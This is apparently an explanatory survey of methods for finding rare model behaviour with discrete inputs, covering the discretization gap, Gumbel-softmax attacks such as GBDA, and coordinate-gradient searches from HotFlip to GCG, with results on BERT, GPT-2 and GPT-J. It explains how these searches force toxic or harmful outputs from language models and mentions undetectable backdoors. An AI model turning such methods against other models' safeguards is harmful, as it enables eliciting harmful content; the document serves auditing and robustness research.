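# Continuous relaxation and discrete search for finding rare behaviour in models with discrete inputs

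## Why rare behaviour is hard to find when inputs are discrete

Many machine-learning models take discrete inputs, such as text, programs, graphs or molecules. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. No valid input lies halfway between two tokens, or between a graph with a certain edge and the same graph without it. People who test these models often look for rare behaviour, meaning an output that a model gives on very few of the inputs it normally receives. They can sample ordinary inputs and wait for the behaviour to appear, or they can search for an input that triggers it.

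*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) treats the search for rare behaviour as an optimization problem and lists four difficulties: few prompts produce the behaviour, the space of prompts is discrete, the model is a complicated non-linear function, and every trial requires running the model.

### Four kinds of discrete input

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used small models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. That vocabulary allows about 7 × 10<sup>46</sup> different ten-token sequences, far too many to try one by one.

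A program is also text, but most changes either break it or alter what it computes. Testers of code models therefore usually work from a fixed list of permitted edits, such as renaming a variable or adding a statement that never runs. The allowed inputs are the programs that can be made from a given starting program by applying those edits.

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them, such as people and their friendships. Each pair of nodes is either joined by an edge or not. A graph of 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs, so there are 2<sup>4950</sup> possible sets of edges.

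A molecule can be represented as a graph in which each atom is labelled with its element and each bond as single, double or triple. Chemistry rules out most combinations of these labels. A neutral carbon atom normally forms four bonds, so replacing one atom or strengthening one bond can turn a valid molecule into one that cannot exist.

### The search problem

Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of allowed inputs, $f$ for the model and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that falls as the model comes closer to showing the behaviour. The search problem is then

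$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ \ell(f(x)).$$

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) state the problem in this form in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, with $\mathcal{X}$ as the set of permitted changes to a given prompt. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) use a slightly broader version in *TROPT*, a software toolkit that collects search methods for text. They look for a trigger, an input fragment that sets off the behaviour, and sum the loss over several prompts containing it, so that the same fragment has to work in all of them.

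For language models, the loss commonly comes from token forcing, in which the tester picks a sequence of tokens $t$ and searches for an input $x$ that makes the model produce it. The loss is $-\log p(t \mid x)$, where $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence after reading $x$. Jones and colleagues point out that if this probability is above one half, then so is the probability of every token in the sequence, and a model that always picks the most likely next token must produce the sequence exactly. With natural logarithms, any loss below about 0.69 is enough to guarantee this. In their experiments, the model often produced the target at much lower probabilities too.

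Most behaviours are harder to score than an exact string. To test whether a model will ever give dangerous advice, for example, a tester needs a proxy score, and the search will find inputs that score well on the proxy but may not produce dangerous advice.

### Whether it can happen, and how often it does

The minimum in the formula above occurs at the worst case, the allowed input on which the model does worst by the stated measure, however unlikely that input is. Finding it determines whether any input triggers the behaviour, but not how often ordinary inputs do. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) made this distinction for neural networks in general in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Formal verification checks whether any input can make a network violate a property, whereas they estimated the proportion of inputs that do.

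The two answers can differ greatly. A model that misbehaves on exactly one ten-token sequence out of 7 × 10<sup>46</sup> has a bad worst case, but a tester who draws sequences at random will almost certainly never see the failure. A probability also requires a distribution over inputs, which a worst case does not. Wu and Hilton define the quantity as the chance that an input from a stated distribution leads to an output with a stated property. The answer therefore depends on the distribution. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found that their estimates for the same behaviours varied substantially between prompt distributions.

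Ordinary sampling is likely to miss a behaviour whose probability is small. If a behaviour occurs on one input in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A service that handles a million such inputs a day will produce it about a hundred times daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from this mismatch in scale between evaluation and deployment. Searching does not solve the problem, because a search looks for failures instead of sampling from the input distribution. A successful search finds an input that fails but does not show how common such inputs are.

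A behaviour can also be rare among the replies to a single prompt, because most language models choose each token partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that one model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of harmful requests when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times. A tester who checks an input only once may therefore overestimate or underestimate how often it produces the behaviour.

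Whether the probability of rare behaviour or the worst case matters depends on who picks the inputs. The probability is the natural thing to measure if the worry is an accident in normal use. Wu and Hilton argue that the worst case still matters because inputs that are rare in training can become much more common when conditions change, especially when somebody chooses them on purpose.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

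Finding an input that produces the behaviour proves that the behaviour exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on that input. But when a search finds nothing, either no such input exists or the search was too weak to find it.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) introduced a test of whether a search's failure to find anything can be trusted, for image classifiers. They kept all of a classifier except its last layer and trained a new last layer, so that the modified classifier was certain to change its answer on at least one image within the allowed distance of each test image. Then they ran the original search on it. If the search finds nothing, it has missed an image known to exist, so its failure on the unmodified classifier is not good evidence that no such image exists there. They applied the test to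 thirteen published defences against manipulated images, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Later attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and stronger attacks broke the other two.

Those inputs were images, where a search can at least follow the gradient freely. For text, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, built a known-answer test from problems they had already solved by brute force. On GPT-2, an early language model, two leading search methods of the time solved 11.1% and 3.1% of the problems. These figures do not carry over to newer methods, but anyone who took either method's failure as a sign of safety would have been wrong on most of the problems. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that for defences that rely on randomness, true worst-case robustness can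 be far lower than measured.

In theory, even a strong search can miss rare behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can alter any classifier so that a slight change to any input, made with a secret key, switches the output. Someone without the key who can only query the original and altered classifiers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two differ. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and concerns deliberately hidden flaws. Accidental failures may be much easier to find, but this is not guaranteed.

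### How a gradient reaches a discrete input

A search can make a pixel slightly brighter or darker, but it can only change a token by replacing it with a different one. With an image, the search can compute the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss along each input number, and adjust all the pixels slightly to reduce the loss. Carlini and colleagues succeeded in every trial when they adjusted images this way, on models related to those where text searches had mostly failed.

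A symbol does have a numerical form inside the model, however, and we can take the gradient with respect to that form. In a vocabulary of four symbols, the one-hot vector of the third is (0, 0, 1, 0), with a 1 at the chosen symbol and 0 everywhere else. The model also stores an embedding for each symbol, a vector of learned numbers that represents it. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the table of embeddings picks out the third row, so looking up an embedding is equivalent to a matrix multiplication.

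From there on, a neural network is ordinary arithmetic, and the arithmetic works just as well if the input vector is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, write the embedding of such a mixture as

$$\mathbf{e}(\pi) = \sum_{j} \pi_j \, \mathbf{e}(j),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the weight on symbol $j$ and $\mathbf{e}(j)$ is that symbol's embedding. If all the weight sits on one symbol, the formula returns the embedding of that symbol, so the model behaves exactly as before on real inputs. In between, the loss changes smoothly with the weights and has a gradient.

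The mixtures of symbols at one position, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, form a simplex, which is a triangle for three symbols and a tetrahedron for four. The real symbols are at its corners. The same geometry appears in *Beyond Hard Masks* (2026), a paper on language models that generate text by gradual refinement. It describes the corresponding region of embedding space as the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Similarly, an edge in a graph can take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1, and an atom can be a mixture of elements.

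A search can use this gradient in two ways. Continuous relaxation leaves the corners and moves through the mixtures. Alternatively, the search can stay on a corner and use the gradient to guess which swap of symbols would help, as *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) does for the characters in a text.

### The discretization gap

Relaxation can find a mixture of tokens with a low loss even when no real token has one. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings −1 and +1, and the loss is $z^2$, where $z$ is the embedding the model receives. A mixture with weight $w$ on the second token has $z = 2w - 1$ and loss $(2w-1)^2$. Gradient descent converges to the equal mixture, $w = 0.5$, where $z = 0$ and the loss is 0. But in use the model accepts only real tokens, and each of them has loss 1. The discretization gap is this increase in loss, from 0 to 1, when a real token replaces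 the mixture.

More optimization would not help here, because the search has already solved the relaxed problem perfectly and its solution lies halfway between the two real tokens. Drawing a token at random from the mixture also fails, since every draw has loss 1. The gap is not always this large. If the loss were $(z - 0.9)^2$, the best mixture would have weight 0.95 on the second token, and rounding it to that token would raise the loss only from 0 to 0.01. The size of the gap depends on whether the low-loss mixtures lie near a corner.

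Methods that stay on the corners avoid the gap, but using gradients to choose swaps can still mislead them, because a gradient describes the loss only near the current point and the next token may be far away. In the same example, the slope of $z^2$ at the token +1 is 2, and the other token is 2 units away in the downhill direction, so a linear estimate predicts that a swap will lower the loss by 4. The actual change is zero.

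Real inputs are among the mixtures, so the lowest loss in the relaxed problem can never be higher than the lowest loss on a real input. A proof that every mixture has a high loss would therefore show that no real input produces the behaviour. Gradient descent cannot provide this proof for a neural network, because it can stop at a local minimum that is not the global minimum.

The gap also appears outside toy examples. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) cites earlier work in which replacing an optimized sequence of embeddings with the nearest real tokens made it perform much worse. Guo and colleagues warn that some of the real texts they draw may fail even when the relaxed loss is low, so they draw several and test each one on the model.

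### Four families of methods

The methods differ mainly in how they deal with this gap. Most need access to the model's weights and gradients (white-box access).

| Family | What the search varies | Access needed | Is the result a real input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax (a differentiable approximation to drawing one symbol at random) | The probability of each symbol at each position | White-box | Only after drawing symbols from the probabilities |
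| Other relaxations | Mixtures of symbols, or the embeddings themselves | White-box | Only after conversion to symbols; in embedding-space attacks, never |
| Coordinate-gradient methods | The symbols of a real input, with the gradient as a guide to swaps | White-box | Yes, at every step |
| Discrete search | The symbols of a real input, by trial and comparison | Losses or outputs only | Yes, at every step |

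Ben-Tov and Sharif use three groups and correctly count Gumbel-softmax among the relaxations. It has its own row in this table because it optimizes a distribution of inputs, from which a tester can draw as many candidates as needed. Unlike the other methods in the table, embedding-space attacks optimize input vectors without ever turning them back into symbols. They can reveal something about the model's internals, but no user could type the inputs they find.

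"Real" in the last column means only that an input is made of real parts. A list of real tokens may turn into different tokens when it is converted to text and tokenized again, and a graph of real atoms and bonds may break the rules of chemistry.

### Four questions for every case

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, tasks and budgets.

1. Did the experimenters know that a solution existed? If they did, every failure counts against the search. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, a project in which AI agents wrote new search methods, used a task of this kind: forcing ten random tokens with an input of fifteen, which is long enough for a solution to exist.

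2. Was the final input real and valid? A low loss on a mixture does not count, and neither does a molecule that no chemist could make or an edited program that no longer does its job.

3. Did the methods have equal compute? A method that runs ten times as long may win for that reason alone. Counting steps is not enough, because a step of one method can cost hundreds of times as much as a step of another. Ben-Tov and Sharif instead cap every run at the same number of arithmetic operations.

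4. Did the experimenters check the results on targets or models that they had not used for tuning? In *Claudini*, automatic tuning of older methods kept lowering the loss on the training targets while the loss on unseen targets stalled. Wu and Hilton guarded against this by developing their methods on four input distributions and fixing them before they tried another four.

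## Gumbel-softmax attacks on text classifiers

A text classifier assigns a passage one of a few labels, such as the topic of a news article. To test one, researchers take a passage that it labels correctly and look for a small rewording that changes the label without changing the meaning for a human reader. In 2021 Guo and colleagues introduced the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) to find such rewordings. They described it as the first general-purpose gradient-based attack on transformers, the family of neural networks behind modern language models.

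GBDA searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single altered text, because gradient descent can adjust continuous probabilities but can't directly adjust discrete text.

### From a table of scores to a real text

For each passage, GBDA keeps a table of scores Θ, with a row for every position and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns each row into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. At the start, in each row, the original token for that position has a high score and all the others have zero, so most draws return the original token.

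The search should lower the average loss of texts drawn from this table. But a small change in a score usually leaves the drawn token unchanged and occasionally switches it to another, so there is no useful gradient. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) describes the workaround that GBDA uses.

Gumbel-softmax builds on an older method for drawing a token at random. The method adds a noise value $g = -\log(-\log u)$ to each token's score, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is then picked with exactly its softmax probability. For example, if three tokens have scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 0.4, their probabilities are 34%, 51% and 15%. If the noise on one draw is 0.8, −0.1 and −0.4, the totals are 2, 1.5 and 0. The first token is picked even though the second has a higher score, and over many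 draws this first token is picked about 34% of the time.

The randomness now sits entirely in the noise, which does not depend on the scores. The only step without a useful gradient is picking the largest total, and Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a softmax:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

Here $\tilde{\pi}_{i,j}$ is the weight on token $j$ at position $i$, and $T$ is a positive number called the temperature. For the totals 2, 1.5 and 0, the weights at $T = 1$ are about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, which is a mixture of all three tokens. At $T = 0.1$ they are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0, which is almost a one-hot vector.

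GBDA feeds the classifier the mixed embedding at each position and computes a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{margin}} + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho\,\big]$$

The first term is a margin loss, $\max(\phi_y - \max_{k \neq y}\phi_k + \kappa,\ 0)$, where $\phi_y$ is the classifier's score for the correct label and $\max_{k \neq y}\phi_k$ is its highest score for any wrong label. If those scores are 4 and 1 and the required margin κ is 2, the loss is 5. It reaches zero once the wrong label leads by 2, and then only the other two terms contribute to the total loss.

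The NLL term encourages fluency by penalizing text that is improbable under a second language model. The similarity term ρ uses contextual embeddings to match each token of the original with the closest token in the altered text. Both terms are penalties weighted by the λ coefficients rather than hard constraints, so the search can accept a change of meaning if it lowers the margin loss enough.

Gradient descent then adjusts the table for 100 steps, averaging over ten sets of noise at each step. GBDA draws real tokens from the finished table and runs the classifier on each resulting text, stopping at the first one that gets a wrong label. Guo and colleagues computed all their accuracies after converting the results to plain text and tokenizing them again, which changed about 2% of the tokens.

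### The temperature trade-off

At a high temperature, the search optimizes mixtures that don't correspond to any text. In the earlier example with two tokens and a loss of $z^2$, a high temperature keeps the weights close to the misleading even mixture regardless of the scores.

At a low temperature, the mixtures resemble real tokens, but the gradients become noisy. If a token has weight $p$, the slope of that weight with respect to the token's own score is $p(1-p)/T$. At $T = 1$, the slope is 0.24 for the first token in the worked example and cannot exceed 0.25. At $T = 0.1$, it is about 0.07, but it would be 2.5 if the noise had tied the two leading tokens. Most draws therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient while a few near-ties dominate it, and an average over ten draws can vary widely from one step to the next.

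Jang and colleagues dealt with this by starting at a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero. In *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (2023), the experimenters had to stop lowering the temperature at a fixed floor because the gradients diverged. Even above that floor, they had to clip occasional exploding gradients that would have ruined the training run. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) shows the trade-off in simulations. At a temperature of 0.1, the average of many gradient estimates was close to the exact gradient. At 1.0, the individual estimates agreed well with one another, but their average drifted further from the exact gradient the longer the simulation ran. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off and looks for estimators with less variance.

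The noise also helps GBDA move away from its starting tokens. GBDA starts close to real tokens, where the slope of the softmax almost vanishes, but the noise sometimes raises another token's weight enough to make the slope larger. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses GBDA's mixtures without the noise because it measures how models respond to small changes rather than searching for texts.

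In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) used Gumbel-softmax to introduce misspellings. They kept the temperature at 1 and added a second loss, computed on the most likely real token at each position, to narrow the discretization gap.

### Results on classifiers from 2018 and 2019

Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on 1,000 passages per task, sampling up to 100 discrete texts for each passage. The main target was BERT. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, and from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp reviews, which are either positive or negative.

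They also tried a transfer attack, which needs no white-box access to the target. They optimized the tables on GPT-2 and tested up to 1,000 draws per passage on BERT, using only BERT's labels. They compared this with three earlier attacks that replace words by trying candidates and comparing the results. TextFooler picks replacements with similar embeddings, while BERT-Attack and BAE pick words that a language model predicts would fit in the gap.

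| BERT's accuracy (%) | AG News | Yelp | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 95.1 | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| GBDA with BERT's gradients | 2.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| GBDA transferred from GPT-2 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6 | 5.1 | 11.4 |
| TextFooler | 12.6 | 6.6 | 13.6 |
| BAE | 13.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |

On Yelp, the transferred attack did better than the attack with direct access to BERT, probably because it had ten times as many draws. The tables built on GPT-2 also reduced IMDB accuracy on ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet from at least 93.8% to between 12.1% and 17.4%.

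The comparison of efficiency is less clear. On AG News, the transfer attack queried BERT an average of 107 times per passage, against 213 for BERT-Attack and 357 for TextFooler. But these counts leave out the optimization on GPT-2, which uses 1,000 noisy mixtures per passage. Guo and colleagues put the total at about 20 seconds per text, similar to BERT-Attack. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a competing method, reports 11.4 seconds for GBDA and 1.0 to 1.7 seconds for the three word-replacement attacks.

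Other researchers who reran GBDA got considerably different results. Liu and colleagues reported accuracies under attack of 3.5% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp, close to the original figures. Hou and colleagues found that GBDA succeeded on only 70.3% of AG News passages, whereas the original result corresponds to about 97%. They had weighted similarity heavily for this dataset because a small weight produced very poor texts. Guo and colleagues had found that a lower similarity weight produces more aggressive changes and transfers better. The success rate therefore depends a good deal on how much the tester lets the meaning change.

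Hou and colleagues also tested classifiers trained to resist such attacks. Against one trained with a method called ASCC, GBDA succeeded on 27.7% of film-review sentences, BAE on 83.5% and TextGrad on 92.0%. A tester who used only GBDA would have thought this classifier far more robust than it was. Part of the reason may be that ASCC perturbs embeddings during training, which could make the gradients at mixed embeddings less informative. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GBDA had an 83.9% success rate against another classifier trained on perturbed embeddings.

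### Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared Gumbel-softmax directly with a discrete search in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, three years before GBDA. Both methods change a fixed number of words, or characters if the classifier reads characters. Each method first chooses which positions to change, then what to put there.

Greedy Attack chooses which words to change and what to replace them with by trial. It blanks out each word in turn to find those that most affect the classifier's output, then tries 500 common words at each chosen position. For a 300-word review with two words to change, that takes 300 + 2 × 500 = 1,300 runs of the classifier.

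Gumbel Attack trains two neural networks, one to score positions and the other to score replacements. Gumbel-softmax lets the gradient pass from the classifier back through the resulting choices. Once trained, the networks can alter a new text without running the classifier, whereas GBDA has to optimize a new table for every text.

Gumbel Attack was the fastest method that Yang and colleagues timed, even counting its training time, but it was much weaker than Greedy Attack. With two words changed per IMDB review, Greedy Attack lowered a small network's accuracy by 75% and Gumbel Attack by 25%. Greedy Attack was the most successful method on all three datasets, while Gumbel Attack did worse than a simpler gradient method on one and a method that only deletes characters on another. Noisy gradients were a problem here too, so on IMDB the network that chose replacements had to be trained first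 on Greedy Attack's objective, using 1,000 reviews.

Gumbel Attack's altered IMDB reviews did transfer better, working about as well on classifiers with a different design, while Greedy Attack's lost some of their effect. This makes sense if Gumbel Attack's networks learn changes that work on most texts, while Greedy Attack finds changes specific to one text and one model. For somebody who wants the worst case for a particular input, Greedy Attack's stronger search is well worth 1,300 runs of a small classifier.

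### Is GBDA general-purpose?

Changing the predicted label counts as a failure of the classifier only if the correct label stays the same. Guo and colleagues checked this with an automatic similarity score, which was above 0.8 in most of the white-box tests. But some of their published examples change the meaning. In one task, the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. The first sentence said that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits where these exist, and the second said that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the classifier switched from contradiction to entailment, as a human reader might well do. In a news example, GBDA changed accession talks with Turkey to talks with Barcelona.

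Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge texts from nine word-replacement attacks, including the three in the table above but not GBDA. People correctly labelled 88.8% of the original reviews as positive or negative, compared with 85.9% of the texts from TextFooler, 71.1% from BERT-Attack and 55.4% from BAE, which is barely better than guessing.

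These attacks ranked in almost the opposite order on the automatic similarity score. In Guo and colleagues' transfer comparison, BAE had the highest similarity on AG News, Yelp and IMDB, and TextFooler had the lowest or tied for it. GBDA's scores lay between those of BAE and BERT-Attack. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts, but it gives little reason to trust a high similarity score as evidence that the original label is still correct.

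Even TextFooler does badly when people judge whether its changes preserve the meaning of the text and not just the label. Participants in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) rated this 3.28 out of 5 on average, below the study's proposed minimum of 4. Misspellings may preserve meaning better. In Liu and colleagues' small human check, accuracy on AG News fell from 90.3% to 80.8%, and the judges could correct most of the altered words.

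With enough draws, the attack can succeed even if few of them fool the classifier. If one draw in twenty does, 100 draws will include a success 99.4% of the time, so a low accuracy after the attack does not show that most draws from the distribution would fool the classifier. GBDA seldom needed that many draws when it had BERT's gradients. Liu and colleagues counted about six queries per AG News passage. The average of 107 in the transfer test seems to include the 8.8% of passages on which all 1,000 draws failed. Those passages would account for 88 of the 107, leaving about 20 queries for each passage on which the attack succeeded. A misclassification that GBDA finds is equally good evidence of a failure however many draws it took.

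GBDA can replace tokens but not insert or delete them. The second language model must have the same token vocabulary as the target, so Hou and colleagues could run the published code only on BERT.

The more serious limit is that changing a classifier's label is much easier than token forcing. An AG News classifier has four labels, so any of three wrong answers counts as a success, and the search starts from a sensible text that may need only one or two changes. In token forcing, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10<sup>14</sup> possible three-token outputs, and only one of them counts. Jones and colleagues point out this difference in the number of acceptable outputs, and when they used GBDA to force three-token outputs from GPT-2, it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

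GBDA's probability table may be part of the difficulty, because GBDA samples the token at each position independently. Suppose a prompt works with tokens A and B together, or with C and D together, but not with A and D or C and B. If the table gives each option a probability of one half, half the sampled pairs will be useless. No table can produce both good pairs without also producing the bad ones, so the search has to settle on one pair. This matters little when changing a single word flips the label, but much more when every token in the prompt has to fit with the others.

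## Swapping one token at a time, and a test with known answers

Coordinate-gradient methods avoid GBDA's problem with independent positions because they work on a single real text and change one token at a time. At each step, the search chooses a position and a new token to put there. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a ten-token input allows about 500,000 swaps, and running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long. These methods instead use the gradient to predict which swaps are worth trying, which takes little compute.

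### Predicting the effect of a swap

If position $i$ holds token $a$ and the search is considering token $b$, the predicted change in loss is

$$\Delta_{a \to b} = \big(\mathbf{e}(b) - \mathbf{e}(a)\big) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\, \ell$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\, \ell$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the embedding at position $i$. Its dot product with the embedding of $b$ minus the embedding of $a$ gives the change in loss from replacing $a$ with $b$, assuming the slope stays constant between them. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same estimate for one-hot vectors, as the gradient's entry for $b$ minus its entry for $a$.

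One forward and one backward run of the model give the gradient at every position, and scoring each possible swap then only requires multiplying two short vectors. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that scoring the whole vocabulary this way took less computation than a single run of any model they used.

The prediction can be badly wrong, though. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number $z$ and the loss is $-z + 3z^2$. The current token is at $z = 0$, where the loss is 0 and the slope is −1, and two other tokens are available.

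| Token | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| $z = 0.2$ | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| $z = 1$ | −1 | +2 |

A search that relies only on the prediction picks the token at $z = 1$ and makes the loss much worse. If the search runs the model on both tokens first, it keeps the one at 0.2, which is close to the best value that any $z$ could give.

The error in this example is $3z^2$, so it grows with the square of the distance. Any token beyond $z = 1/3$ raises the loss, but the gradient predicts a larger improvement the further away the token is. The ranking is therefore least reliable for the distant tokens it favours.

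### From HotFlip to GCG

The main methods of this kind all use some version of this estimate. They differ mostly in how many of the suggested swaps they try on the model before keeping one.

HotFlip, from 2017, relies almost entirely on the estimate. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it on a classifier that reads news articles character by character. To make several changes, HotFlip runs a beam search, which keeps a few partly altered texts and extends each with the changes with the best predicted scores. The search runs the model on each altered text to get a new gradient, but does not compare the true losses of competing swaps. For a beam of $b$ texts and $r$ changes, the search takes about $br$ forward runs and as many backward runs. Testing every swap would take about $brL|V|$ forward runs, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet.

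This was good enough for the character classifier. HotFlip fooled it on more than 90% of the articles, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. For a classifier that reads whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues added rules to preserve the meaning, and HotFlip then found one- or two-word changes that fooled the classifier for only 2% of the sentences.

Wallace and colleagues extended the idea to triggers that work on many inputs. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, used it to shortlist tokens for each position, and then compared those tokens by their actual loss on the batch. For sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, adding one word could lower a classifier's accuracy from about 90% to below 1%. They also tried a form of continuous relaxation but found the swap estimate converged faster.

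Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used a similar search for a benign purpose, to find out what a language model had already learned. They looked for extra words that would help it fill in a blank correctly. AutoPrompt takes one position at a time, shortlists $k$ tokens by their predicted effect, runs the model on all $k$, and keeps the best. It computes the gradient on one batch of examples and compares the candidates on another, so it is less likely to keep a token that only works on the first batch. With AutoPrompt's words, the model RoBERTa labelled 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt that Shin and colleagues had written by hand. They describe such results as a lower bound on what the model knows, since a better prompt might reveal more.

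In 2023 Jones and colleagues introduced ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent). Like AutoPrompt, it works on one position at a time and runs the model on a shortlist of tokens. AutoPrompt ranks the vocabulary using the gradient at the current token, whereas ARCA tries several random tokens in that position and averages their gradients. Jones and colleagues suggest that the average is less noisy and describes the loss better over long distances.

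This helps in the example above, where the slopes at $z = 0$, 0.2 and 1 are −1, 0.2 and 5, which average 1.4. A line with that slope correctly puts the token at $z = 1$ last. It also wrongly puts the current token ahead of the one at 0.2, but a search that runs the model on both will correct that mistake.

ARCA can also search for the output together with the prompt, which is useful when a tester wants a certain kind of output but no exact string. An ordinary gradient works badly here because it measures how an output token affects the probability of later tokens, but not how probable that token is given the earlier ones. For the last output token, the gradient of the output's probability is therefore zero. A single run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token, so ARCA computes the missing part exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest.

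*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). GCG goes back to the gradient at the current token, but uses it to shortlist replacements for every position rather than for one chosen in advance. It then runs the model on a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues found that GCG did much better than AutoPrompt with the same number of model runs per step.

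| Method | Where it takes the gradient | Swaps it tries on the model before keeping one |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | At the current symbol | None; it follows the predicted scores |
| AutoPrompt | At the current token | The whole shortlist for one position |
| ARCA | At several random tokens, then averages | The whole shortlist for one position |
| GCG | At the current token | A random sample from the shortlists for all positions |

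Ben-Tov and Sharif cite GCG as an example of how a subtle change to an algorithm can make a large practical difference. The change probably helps because some positions have no useful swap at a given step. If AutoPrompt picks one of those positions, it wastes all its model runs for that step, while GCG spreads the same number of runs over the whole input.

### How well gradients rank the swaps

All these methods assume that the gradient ranks swaps better than chance. In *Functional Homotopy*, Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) tested this on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. At four positions in each of 20 prompts, they tried every token in the vocabulary and recorded the loss. This takes about 2.6 million model runs for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and gives the true ranking of the swaps at those 80 positions.

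They then compared this ranking with the gradient's, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The gradient scored between 0.503 and 0.517, and a random ranking scored about 0.50. For small changes to images, the same comparison typically gives more than 0.90. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between tokens, which can be too large for a linear estimate to be accurate.

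The gradient could still be useful for making a shortlist despite these scores. Two random rankings of 32,000 tokens share about half of their top halves but only about 1% of their top 1%, so a random ranking can score 0.50 only if the measure gives roughly equal weight to every depth of the list. The search methods use only the very top, where a gradient could put more good swaps than chance would, even if it orders the rest of the vocabulary almost at random.

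Jones and colleagues' results suggest that the gradient does contribute something. When the target output is fixed, ARCA and AutoPrompt differ only in where they take the gradient, and ARCA succeeded about twice as often on the hardest targets. If the gradient had no effect on the quality of the shortlist, where it was taken should not have mattered.

Even a useful gradient may not be worth the time it takes to compute. Wang and colleagues found that a step with gradients took 85% longer than one that picked candidate swaps at random, so a random search can take 185 steps in the time a gradient search takes 100. This fits the later finding that a gradient-free variant can match GCG.

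### What ARCA found in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues built ARCA to audit language models, and in 2023 they used it on a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Neither model was trained to refuse requests, so they tested only whether a short prompt could lead to a given kind of output.

The first task was to find prompts that would produce particular toxic comments. The test used 992 comments of one to three tokens from a public collection, and each method ran five times per comment, with prompts of two to eight tokens. The prompt could not share any tokens with the comment, which ruled out simple copying. ARCA nearly always did better than AutoPrompt and GBDA, but on three-token comments every method failed more often than it succeeded.

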